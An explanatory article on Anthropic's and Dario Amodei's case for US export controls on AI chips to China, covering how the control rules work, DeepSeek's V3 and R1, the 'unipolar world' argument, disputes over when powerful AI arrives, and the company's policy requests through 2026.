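# Anthropic's case for chip export controls and a unipolar AI world

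## Chips, export controls and the companies involved

Anthropic is the US company that develops the Claude AI models. Since January 2025, it and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have pressed the US government to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Anthropic does not make chips, and these come mostly from Nvidia, another US company. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argues that the supply of chips will decide which countries have the most powerful AI, and that if China cannot get enough chips, the result may be a "unipolar world" in which only the US and its allies have such AI.

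### What the chips do

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Building and using the model both require multiplying and adding these numbers on an enormous scale. An AI accelerator is a chip that does thousands of these operations at a time, and people in the field call this kind of processing capacity "compute". Nvidia's accelerators grew out of its graphics processing units (GPUs), chips for drawing video games, and are still called GPUs. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, makes the best-known Chinese alternative, the Ascend series. In early 2025, the Washington think tank CSIS judged in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that Huawei was one to two generations behind in both chip performance and manufacturing ability.

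Developers need computing power both to train AI models and to run them. Training sets a model's parameters. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and a program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, repeating this across trillions of pieces of text. A training run lasts weeks or months and uses thousands of chips at once, all of which must keep exchanging results. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trained its GPT-4 model on roughly 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, according to CSIS. Running a finished model, or inference, happens every time somebody asks it a question. A single answer takes few chips, but serving millions of users takes many. A chip that is poor for training can be quite good for inference. According to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, some Chinese companies were running their models on Huawei's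 chips as of November 2026 but until recently had largely preferred Nvidia's for training.

So far, models trained with more compute have been more capable. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law, and Amodei and several of his later co-founders were among the first to document it, when they worked at OpenAI. Amodei illustrates it with made-up figures. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%, so each further gain of 20 percentage points takes a model that costs ten times as much. The pattern is empirical rather than proven, and Amodei says a single curve oversimplifies it, since models differ in what they are good at.

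Better methods shift the curve. If engineers make training twice as efficient, the 40% model costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei thinks chip purchases rise as a result, because a more capable model is worth so much that companies put every saving into training a bigger one. If efficiency gains reduced the need for chips instead, denying chips to a rival would matter less every year.

### How a US export control works

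The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the US export controls. It keeps a list of products, each with a technical definition, and anyone shipping a listed product to a restricted destination needs a licence first. BIS can review applications case by case or start from a presumption of approval or denial, and a presumption of denial is in practice a ban.

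BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names companies and institutions instead of products. A supplier needs a licence to sell to anyone on it, and Huawei has been on it since 2019. The controls also apply outside the US. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, a chip made in Taiwan can count as controlled if US equipment or software went into making it, which is true of almost all advanced chips.

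Controls on AI chips began with letters that the government sent to Nvidia and its US competitor AMD in late August 2022. The letters required licences for certain shipments to China, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*. The general rule followed on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave mainly military reasons for the rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It said China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons, and to speed up military planning. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

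A chip fell under the 2022 rule if it met two conditions. First, the number of operations it could perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, had to be at least 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers reaches this threshold (300 × 16 = 4,800), as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Second, the chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Most applications to sell such chips to China faced a presumption of denial. The rule also restricted machinery for making advanced chips, so that Chinese factories could not easily fill the gap, and tightened the licensing terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

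The controls applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid them by making a chip that missed one. Within months, Nvidia built the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in its guide to the rules that this was legal. BIS still considered it a failure of the rule, because the new chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

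The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore rewrote the test on 17 October 2023. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), it announced that link speed no longer counted, which was enough to catch the H800. It also wanted to restrict weaker chips that a buyer might use in larger numbers. Simply lowering the processing score limit from 4,800 to 1,600 would have restricted gaming chips and obsolete models too, as CSET explains, so BIS added "performance density", a measure of how advanced a chip is, calculated by dividing its processing score by its area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needs a regular licence if it scores 4,800 or more, or if it scores 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92.

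A chip that scores 2,000 with 250 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 8 and needs a licence. With 800 square millimetres, the same score gives a density of 2.5, low enough for the chip to go to China freely. BIS put a band of chips between these cases under a lighter procedure, in which the seller notifies the agency and it has 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) interpreted the revision as a message to chip designers that building a special product for China was a waste of money, because the rules would eventually restrict it. Nvidia nevertheless built the H20 for China. The chip fell below the new limits, with far less processing power than the H100, and was still legal to sell in January 2025. Amodei describes it as less efficient for training but more efficient for running models, and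 thought Washington should ban it too.

The H20, H100, H800 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and the later argument about licences was over this chip.

| Chip | What it is | Sale to China under the October 2022 rule | Sale to China under the October 2023 rule, to January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Full-strength chip for training and running models | Licence needed, denial presumed | Licence needed, denial presumed |
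| H800 | H100 with slower links, for the Chinese market | No licence needed | Licence needed, denial presumed |
| H20 | Much weaker processor, better at running models than at training them | Not yet on the market | No licence needed |
| H200 | H100 with more and faster memory | Not yet on the market | Licence needed, denial presumed |

The 2023 revision also took into account where a buyer's parent company had its headquarters, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the rule by ordering through a foreign subsidiary. In an example from CSET, BIS would probably refuse an application to send H100s to a Saudi Arabian subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, but would probably approve one for a subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud. BIS also put two Chinese designers of AI chips, Biren and Moore Threads, on the Entity List along with their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all,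 so that contract manufacturers would need a licence to supply them with chips. A large gap remained because Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips by the hour from data centres in other countries. The US government moved to require licences for such rentals only in November 2026. The AI Diffusion Rule, one of the Biden administration's last acts, extended limits on chips to most of the world in January 2025.

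### DeepSeek's two releases

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng founded it in July 2023, and the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer owns and finances it. On 26 December 2024, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run or alter its trained parameters. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It did better than both on mathematics, worse on factual questions in English, and slightly worse than Sonnet on software engineering.

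DeepSeek-V3's cost attracted more notice than its scores. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company put the training run at 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company noted that this figure excludes all the earlier research and trial runs, but much of the later commentary dropped that caveat. Still, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse, had taken 30.84 million hours on the better H100. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses this comparison to argue that capabilities could keep rising for a while even if compute stopped growing.

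DeepSeek's savings came from several engineering techniques. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), because its "mixture of experts" design sends each token through a small part of the network. DeepSeek's engineers also ran much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which take less computing power to process than longer ones. They arranged the training so that the chips kept calculating while data travelled between them, which helped because Nvidia had deliberately slowed the links between these chips.

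All of this is consistent with the scaling laws. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) give 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek's figure is therefore believable if the inputs are right. Outsiders can confirm the model's size from the published parameters, but they have to rely on DeepSeek for the amount of training text.

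R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a "reasoning" model, one that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and OpenAI had introduced the type the previous autumn with o1. DeepSeek started from V3's base model and applied reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the first version, R1-Zero, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program scored every answer for correctness and format, checking mathematics against the known result and code against test cases. Training then made the better answers likelier and the worse ones less likely, according to how far each reward *r* lay from the group's average:

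advantage = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without worked examples of reasoning, yet its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in one answer, so DeepSeek produced R1 by adding worked examples and further rounds of training to make the output readable.

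DeepSeek (2025) announced R1, claimed that it performed on a par with o1, and published its parameters under a licence that allows almost any use. DeepSeek also released six smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. The licence allows anyone else to distil R1 in the same way.

Within a week, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia's share price had fallen by about 17%. Investors seem to have reasoned that if good models needed so few chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. The timing is a little odd, since the $5.6 million figure was for V3 and had been public for a month.

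The same reasoning also counted against the export controls. The US government had spent more than two years trying to slow Chinese AI by restricting its access to chips, yet a Chinese company had come close to the best US models using about two thousand chips with reduced performance. Either the controls were leaking or chips mattered less than supporters of the controls believed. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a Brookings commentary published on 29 January, argued that the controls might even be speeding China up, because scarcity was pushing its engineers to do more with less, while US chip companies lost sales.

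V3 doesn't clearly support that conclusion. The H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023, so a model trained on H800s mostly shows what the loophole in the 2022 rule let through. It shows much less about how the 2023 rule would perform once China's existing chips aged. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* also quotes Liang saying in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on advanced chips, never money. But the controls plainly did not keep China from building strong models, if that was ever the aim, because a talented company could work around them for a year or two. Amodei, whose company made one of the models V3 had nearly matched, published his reply on the same day as the Brookings commentary.

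## The January 2025 essay and its argument for a unipolar world

The reply was Amodei's second argument for the controls that month. On 6 January 2025, two weeks before DeepSeek released R1, he and Matt Pottinger had published an op-ed in the Wall Street Journal, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*. Pottinger had been a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration and now ran the China programme at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) told the incoming administration that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. They argued that whoever advanced most in the next four years would be much stronger for decades afterwards, because gains in AI would "likely compound".

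They also answered the objection that buyers would switch to Chinese chips. They wrote that Huawei's chips were much worse than Nvidia's and that no noteworthy cluster of them existed outside China. The head of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, expected restrictions on such machines to keep China 10 to 15 years behind the West in high-end manufacturing.

The essay of 29 January, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, repeats much of this and adds the idea of unipolar and bipolar worlds. It mainly argues that DeepSeek had not weakened the case for the controls. Amodei thought DeepSeek had made them "even more existentially important than they were a week ago".

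### The argument in six premises

Amodei's name for AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things is "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His argument runs as follows:

1. Powerful AI will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars to make, and is "most likely to happen in 2026-2027".
2. Several US companies will "definitely" have that many chips.
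3. China will have them only if the export controls fail. Its own chips won't compete with US-made ones "any time soon", and well-enforced controls are "the only thing" that can keep it from getting millions of chips.
4. If China can't get them, only the US and its allies will have powerful AI, "at least temporarily".
5. AI systems can eventually help to make smarter AI systems, so there is "at least the possibility" that the US and its allies could turn a temporary lead into a durable advantage.
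6. This is better than a world in which China has powerful AI too. China's government is authoritarian, and Amodei thinks it could put more talent and money into military uses of AI than the US would, and so come out ahead even from parity.

He concludes that the US should keep the controls and close the gaps in them.

Amodei is much more confident about chips than about what follows from them. He has no doubt that US companies will get their chips, or that export controls will determine whether China does. But he says it is "unclear" whether a unipolar world will last, and that the US and its allies "might" take a long-lasting lead. Three weeks earlier, he and Pottinger were bolder and called compounding likely. With these hedges, the essay predicts a head start of unknown length and treats lasting dominance as a possibility.

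Premise 4 also depends on China not stealing a trained model, which is a file. The essay doesn't discuss this risk, but Amodei did a week later in an interview with ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's newsletter and podcast about China. He said that stopping a state from stealing the best models for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible with help from US counterintelligence and from AI systems that are good at cybersecurity. In his view, a thief could run a stolen model fairly easily but would find it much harder to develop the next one from it. A shortage of chips would also limit how many copies the thief could run, so the controls would still matter after a theft, but China would have powerful AI and the world would no longer be unipolar.

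### What "unipolar" and "bipolar" mean here

For Amodei, the world is unipolar if only the US and its allies have powerful AI, and bipolar if both the US and China have it. Scholars of international relations use these words for the distribution of power in general. They usually call the Cold War bipolar, since no other country matched the US or the Soviet Union, and the years after the Soviet collapse in 1991 unipolar. Amodei's definition depends only on who has powerful AI, so the world could be unipolar in his sense even if China kept its nuclear weapons and enormous industrial base. He expects military and economic power to follow from the technology, but that is a separate prediction and could be wrong even if the world became unipolar in his sense.

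Amodei's single pole includes the US, its allies and several competing companies. Nothing in the essay suggests that one company should have powerful AI to itself. It is less clear how the allies would get it, because the companies he lists in the interview as able to train frontier models are all American except DeepSeek.

In a footnote to the sentence about a durable advantage, Amodei writes that the goal is to keep China and other authoritarian countries from "gaining military dominance", not to deny them the benefits of AI. He says everyone should get the advances in science, medicine and quality of life. He told ChinaTalk that US companies could keep the models on their own computers and rent them to Chinese users for work on, say, cancer drugs or energy production, while refusing requests about hydrogen bombs or how to find nuclear submarines.

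Under this arrangement, China would get the benefits on terms that US companies or the US government could change at any time, which is unlikely to reassure Beijing. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek, and a Procurement IP Manifesto* translated one Chinese reaction to the interview, in which a WeChat commentator agreed that AI safety mattered but warned against people who used it as a shield for "technological hegemony".

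Some American readers disliked being asked to choose between American and Chinese dominance. The reporter of 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* (2025) understood Amodei to be offering a world under all-powerful American AI or one under all-powerful Chinese AI, and asked why people could not decide against weaponising the technology at all. The article also pointed out that US companies were using AI for military purposes too, citing OpenAI's partnership with the weapons maker Anduril.

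The essay does not answer this, but Amodei did in the interview. He said that one law can bind all US companies, whereas no law binds both the US and China. He thought talks with China were worth trying, and guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer. A larger gain would require overwhelming evidence that AI threatened every country, and he did not think such evidence existed in early 2025. He had therefore considered a third option and thought it improbable, which is more defensible than the stark choice in the essay.

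### Whether DeepSeek broke the cost trend

The reported $5.6 million training run for DeepSeek's V3 was a problem for the first premise, since it suggested that powerful AI might not take millions of chips. Amodei answers that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend, and that forecasts of the chips needed for powerful AI already allow for that trend.

Amodei starts with how quickly better methods make training cheaper. In 2020 his team estimated that algorithmic progress alone cut the cost of a given result by a factor of 1.68 a year. He guesses that the total rate had reached "maybe ~4x/year" by 2025. Training a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should therefore have cost three to four times less by the end of 2024 than when those models were new.

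V3 was also somewhat worse than they were. Amodei puts the difference at about 2x on the scaling curve, meaning that with the same methods a model only as good as V3 would have cost half as much as the US models. He considers this generous to DeepSeek. The two factors multiply:

expected saving = 4 (a year's progress) × 2 (a weaker model) = 8

An eightfold saving would thus be "totally normal". He says Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If it cost $40 million, the trend would predict $5 million for V3, slightly less than DeepSeek's figure.

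The calculation uses the top of his range. He also says that V3 came close to US models 7 to 10 months older, and at 4x a year costs fall by a factor of only 2.2 in 7 months and 3.2 in 10. Doubling these gives an expected cost reduction of 4.5 to 6.3 times. For a model that cost $30 million, the expected cost is then $4.7 million to $6.7 million, a range that includes DeepSeek's figure. His conclusion therefore still holds with less favourable numbers, provided the 4x is about right. At the old rate of 1.68x, V3 would have cost about half of what the trend predicts.

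The 4x is a guess, though Amodei has some support for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, did better on almost every benchmark and was about ten times cheaper to use. But the price also reflects profit margins and the cost of running the model, so it is only indirect evidence about training. *Anthropic CEO* (2025), a post on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, also disputes the comparison of the models' ages. It says the Sonnet that clearly beat V3 at coding was a later version, closer in age to V3. If so, V3 had less time to benefit from the trend, which favours DeepSeek, but it was also further behind the newest US model at the same moment, which favours Amodei.

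R1 impressed Amodei less than V3 did. Training by reward was new in 2024, and companies had spent so little on it that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. For a while, therefore, any company with a good base model could make a reasoning model cheaply. Amodei expected this to end as companies began to spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on this stage of training, and the number of chips would then matter again.

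Amodei also compares whole companies instead of single training runs. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, had reported that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei reckoned this was within a factor of two or three of what the main US companies had. On these numbers DeepSeek was never very short of chips, so its success is weak evidence of what a company can do with too few.

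### Why cheaper training makes chips more valuable

Amodei expects both US and Chinese companies to adopt DeepSeek's methods and spend the savings on smarter models. On his illustrative scaling curve, a $10 million model scores 40% and a $100 million model scores 60%. A US company might spend $100 million while a Chinese company, short of chips, spends $10 million. If training becomes twice as efficient for both, each gains about 6 percentage points, so they score about 66% and 46% and the Chinese company is still 20 points behind.

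As long as both sides have the same methods, greater efficiency neither closes nor widens the gap between them. But each chip provides more capability, so a shipment of chips to China does more for Chinese AI than it would have done a year earlier. This is a good reason to keep the controls, which is all that Amodei's argument requires. It is a weaker reason to think the controls had become more important within a week, since he also says that DeepSeek was on a trend everyone should have known about.

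Amodei gave ChinaTalk a better argument. He said that three to five companies, all in the US, had previously been able to make frontier or near-frontier models. Now a Chinese company could too, and whether it could keep up depended on getting far more chips. Export controls therefore mattered more than when China had no company that could use a million chips well, since without one the chips would not have made it much of a threat.

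Amodei also denies that DeepSeek's chips showed the controls had failed. He writes that the controls were not designed to stop purchases of a few tens of thousands of chips, and that a buyer can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. DeepSeek's H800s and H20s had probably reached China legally, but its H100s, about 10,000 according to the SemiAnalysis report, must have come through smugglers or shell companies. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) attributes DeepSeek's success partly to failures in how the US had implemented earlier controls, and the H800 loophole supports that criticism. CSIS agrees, however, that the controls could still work if Washington prevented large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei from offering a viable alternative.

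### How long the lead could last

The essay does not specify how long the lead should be. In the interview, Amodei said the US should aim for a two-year lead and that a larger gap "isn't feasible". Some of that time, perhaps six months, could go into making US models safe.

A two-year limit is hard to reconcile with a durable advantage if the advantage means better models. It makes more sense if the lasting part is what the US does with those two years. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the world would eventually need some kind of international governance of AI, and that he hoped the US would lead in setting it up, from a position of strength. "The plan isn't just like, crush our adversaries," he said, and he doubted that this would even work. The essay describes a "commanding and long-lasting lead on the global stage", while the interview describes a temporary lead that helps the US negotiate.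 These are different aims, and someone who read only the essay would miss the second.

Amodei's own cost trend also suggests that a unipolar world would be short-lived. If the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of four each year, and all of that comes from better methods, a model that needs a million chips to train would need about 60,000 two years later. DeepSeek reportedly had close to that many already. China would then have powerful AI, so the world would be bipolar by Amodei's definition, though US models would presumably be much better by then and the US might still be well ahead.

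A Chinese AI engineer made a broader version of this objection in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* (2025). He argued that the US won't monopolise AI, China won't be locked out, and export controls can change the competition's pace but not stop the technology from spreading. Amodei could accept nearly all of this, because he claims only that the pace matters a great deal for a few years. Whether he is right depends mainly on when powerful AI arrives.

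### The dispute over the date

Amodei concedes that China will probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years. He told ChinaTalk that this was "almost irrelevant", because the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest, and policy should aim at those years.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, applies the same reasoning to a longer timeline. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), he argues that if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, the controls do less good and more harm. They may push China to build its own advanced chips and the rest of the industry to arrange its supply chains beyond US control. After President Trump announced looser chip controls in December 2025, Brookings published a similar argument that, if superintelligence is not imminent, strict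 controls mostly shut US suppliers out of the high end of the world's biggest chip market and leave it to Chinese competitors.

Ding doubts the date because, he says, people have been telling him that human-level AI is two years away since he started working on AI governance in 2017. He calls it "always two years away from being two years away". He made this objection to Amodei's essay in 2025 and repeated it in May 2026, when Anthropic published a new paper with two scenarios for 2028. He asked why the date had moved from 2026 to 2028.

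The new paper's wording doesn't quite support him. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says the company expects transformative AI "to have arrived" by 2028, and an arrival in 2027 would fit both that statement and the 2025 essay. The paper also says that the "country of geniuses" may be close at hand. A month later, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", which points to mid-2027 to mid-2028. Anthropic (2025) gave the other early estimate in a March 2025 submission to the US government, which said such systems could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027".

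| When | Source | Estimate for powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2025 | Amodei and Pottinger | Likely by 2027 |
| 29 January 2025 | Amodei | Most likely in 2026–2027 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Possible as soon as late 2026 or 2027 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Expected to have arrived by 2028 |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Likely after one or two more years of scaling |

In January 2025, the middle of Amodei's range was the start of 2027, about 23 months away. In June 2026, it was near the end of 2027, about 18 months away. The expected date had come only about 5 months closer in some 17 months. Ding is right that the date moved later by roughly a year, and that most of the waiting time had been added back. He is wrong that the date had not come any closer, although two such loosely phrased estimates can't settle much.

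AI capabilities had changed far more. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that in four years models had gone from struggling to write a single coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave to selected partners in April 2026, could find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks without human help. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. In November 2026 the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

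If the proof stands, it is well beyond what most scientists could do, and the 2025 prediction of AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners looks much less fanciful than it did. But Amodei's definition covers almost all things, and by that standard powerful AI had not arrived in late 2026, as he said himself in an essay of 30 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, quotes him as saying that AI could not yet build its own successor but "may be capable of it in the near future". Mowshowitz, who is not a sceptic, wrote in *AI #195*, a week before his report on the proof, that AI able to do all remote work might come within a year if trends continued, but might not.

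A one-year delay would matter little to the case for controls. The US would have to enforce them somewhat longer, and by Amodei's estimate China's chip industry would still be many years behind. A ten-year delay would ruin the case. Ding thinks a delay that long is plausible even if the models arrive on time, because armies and economies take so long to reorganise around a new technology. In his research, electricity took decades to change militaries, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He sees early signs of the same problem with AI in an OpenAI experiment in which AI wrote all the code for a product. Three engineers still had to redesign their work around it, and for a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up poor code.

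One of Ding's readers replied that Ding had hardly considered the possibility that AI would improve itself very quickly. Electricity never helped to invent better electricity, and AI that could do the reorganising itself might spread much faster than past technologies. The experiment shows that AI could not yet do this unaided on a small software project, but it is weak evidence about systems a year or two later. Ding's historical cases are still the best evidence available on how fast armies adopt general-purpose technologies, and they count against Anthropic's claim in *2028* that a government could field new military capabilities "in weeks, not years".

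## What Anthropic has asked governments to do

Amodei thought the controls would matter most in the few years before powerful AI arrived, so Anthropic asked for changes that the US government could make quickly. It sent its first list to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 6 March 2025, five weeks after Amodei's essay on DeepSeek (Anthropic, 2025). The Trump administration was collecting ideas for an "AI Action Plan", and much of Anthropic's reply covered other matters, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and building 50 gigawatts of extra power for AI by 2027. Its specific requests on export controls were mostly about finished chips. Over the next 21 months, it added requests about the machines that make chips, the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the copying of US models.

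### Chips and the Diffusion Rule

The H20, which Amodei already wanted banned, came first on the March list. Anthropic pointed out that reasoning models such as R1 learn by generating text. The H20 does this very well, so it is useful for training these models as well as for serving customers. In April the government began to require licences for the H20. For about three months, this gave Anthropic the restriction it wanted.

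Most of the other requests concerned smuggling through third countries, and they built on the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. Most other countries were in Tier 2 and faced caps on how many they could import. Adversaries, including China, were in Tier 3 and faced the strictest controls. The rule also restricted exports of the parameters, or "weights", of the most advanced models, unless their developers had published them.

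Anthropic wanted a lower limit on how many chips a buyer in a Tier 2 country could order without a licence, but did not propose a number. The limit was about 1,700 H100s, worth roughly $40 million, and orders within it did not count towards the country's cap. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) warns that a smuggler could place several orders just under the limit. Thirty front companies ordering 1,699 chips each could collect about 51,000, roughly DeepSeek's whole reported stock, without any official reviewing the sales.

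Anthropic also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 US chips. The agreement would require them to align their export controls with those of the US, act against smugglers and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. Anthropic asked for more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security to check compliance, and for government help in protecting AI companies' models from theft.

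Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the company sent to the Commerce Department on 29 April, repeats the requests about third countries and adds that the agreements should also cover remote use of chips by Chinese customers. Most of the comment defends the rule itself. Anthropic argued that the rule would do more good each year because it limited China to chips of a fixed standard while US chips kept improving. It estimated that chips improve twofold every two years, and that by 2027 training on older, permitted chips could cost ten times as much as training on new ones. At that rate a tenfold gap takes about 6.6 years to develop, so the estimate is reasonable for a buyer limited to chips like Nvidia's A100, released in 2020.

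It also assumes that China's own chips don't improve much. Anthropic's evidence was that Huawei's newest Ascend did only 14% more calculations per watt than the 2019 model, whereas Nvidia's newest chip did 167% more than the A100.

Anthropic also wanted to keep the rule because it feared that US companies would build their data centres wherever they found cheap electricity and generous subsidies. Within three to five years, it thought, the US might depend on foreign countries for computing, as it already did for solar panels and batteries. The rule capped how much computing power could go abroad. Countries that wanted a lot of it would have to invest in US data centres and follow US export rules.

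Companies were supposed to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The tiers and the 1,700-chip allowance that Anthropic wanted to lower never came into force.

### From the H20 to the H200

In July the administration reversed its decision on the H20 as well. The same month it published the AI Action Plan, which called for denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries. Anthropic praised most of the plan but pointed out that selling the H20 to China was hard to reconcile with it.

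Officials had testified that Huawei already made chips with more raw computing power than the H20. Anthropic replied that memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, mattered more for running reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so at 8 bits per parameter the hardware has to read about 37 gigabytes to write one token. Hardware that reads 4,000 gigabytes a second can therefore give one user at most about 108 tokens a second, however fast it multiplies. No Chinese chip matched the H20's bandwidth, according to Anthropic, and Huawei was struggling to make enough chips of any kind.

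Anthropic also disagreed that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on the US. It thought the Chinese government would pursue self-reliance either way, and US chips would only meet China's needs in the meantime. The administration kept to its new policy.

Anthropic tried again in the Senate that December. Its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, but in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) criticised the Biden administration for moving too slowly. He welcomed Trump's refusal to sell China Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, and urged him to refuse anything close to them in performance, including the H200.

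Anthropic lost this argument too. Later in December the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, almost 18 times DeepSeek's reported stock. None had shipped by that date, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped sending H200s to China. Chinese policy may explain part of the delay, since Beijing is approving imports of these chips while also limiting them, according to Lawfare.

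### Machines, rented chips and copied models

Chhabra's testimony also included Anthropic's first detailed request for controls on chipmaking machines. He called them the "most durable leverage" the US had. A country can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, but to make its own it needs a full set of complicated machines, spare parts, and engineers to service them. Companies in several countries make these machines, and US allies had weaker controls than the US, so a Chinese factory could buy from a company in an allied country what a US company could not sell. Chhabra wanted the allies to match the US rules. He also wanted bans on selling certain tools to anyone in China, an end to servicing for advanced Chinese factories, and a ban on Chinese tools in US factories.

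His other new request was about access without ownership. A Chinese company could rent advanced chips from a cloud provider, use US models over the internet, or buy through a subsidiary in a third country. Anthropic had already restricted access to Claude on its own. It had never offered Claude in China, and in September 2025 it also banned companies anywhere that are majority-owned by entities headquartered in China or another restricted country. For example, a Singaporean company that was 60% owned by a Chinese company lost access, even if all its staff were in Singapore.

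Chhabra said Anthropic imposed the ban because Chinese law can compel these companies to share data with the intelligence services, and because it did not want Claude to help Chinese AI products win customers around the world. To his knowledge, no other frontier AI company had gone this far. He said Anthropic had put national security ahead of its near-term profit, although he gave no figure for the lost revenue. He asked Congress and the administration to consider similar restrictions for the whole industry.

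In its May 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic returned to rented chips, complaining that the controls still let Chinese companies train models on restricted US chips in data centres abroad. The Financial Times had reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their main models this way in South-East Asia. Anthropic also accused Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of US models for distillation. It asked for a law making clear that such "distillation attacks" are illegal, and for help in sharing evidence about them with competitors and the government. It also wanted Washington to promote US AI abroad, so that Chinese suppliers would have fewer customers.

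The government was more receptive on these issues. The White House had already issued a memo on distillation, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill against it. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on offshore rentals in November 2026, about 18 months after Anthropic first raised remote access in its comment on the Diffusion Rule.

| Request | Chips | Chipmaking machines | Offshore compute | Use of US models |
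|---|---|---|---|---|
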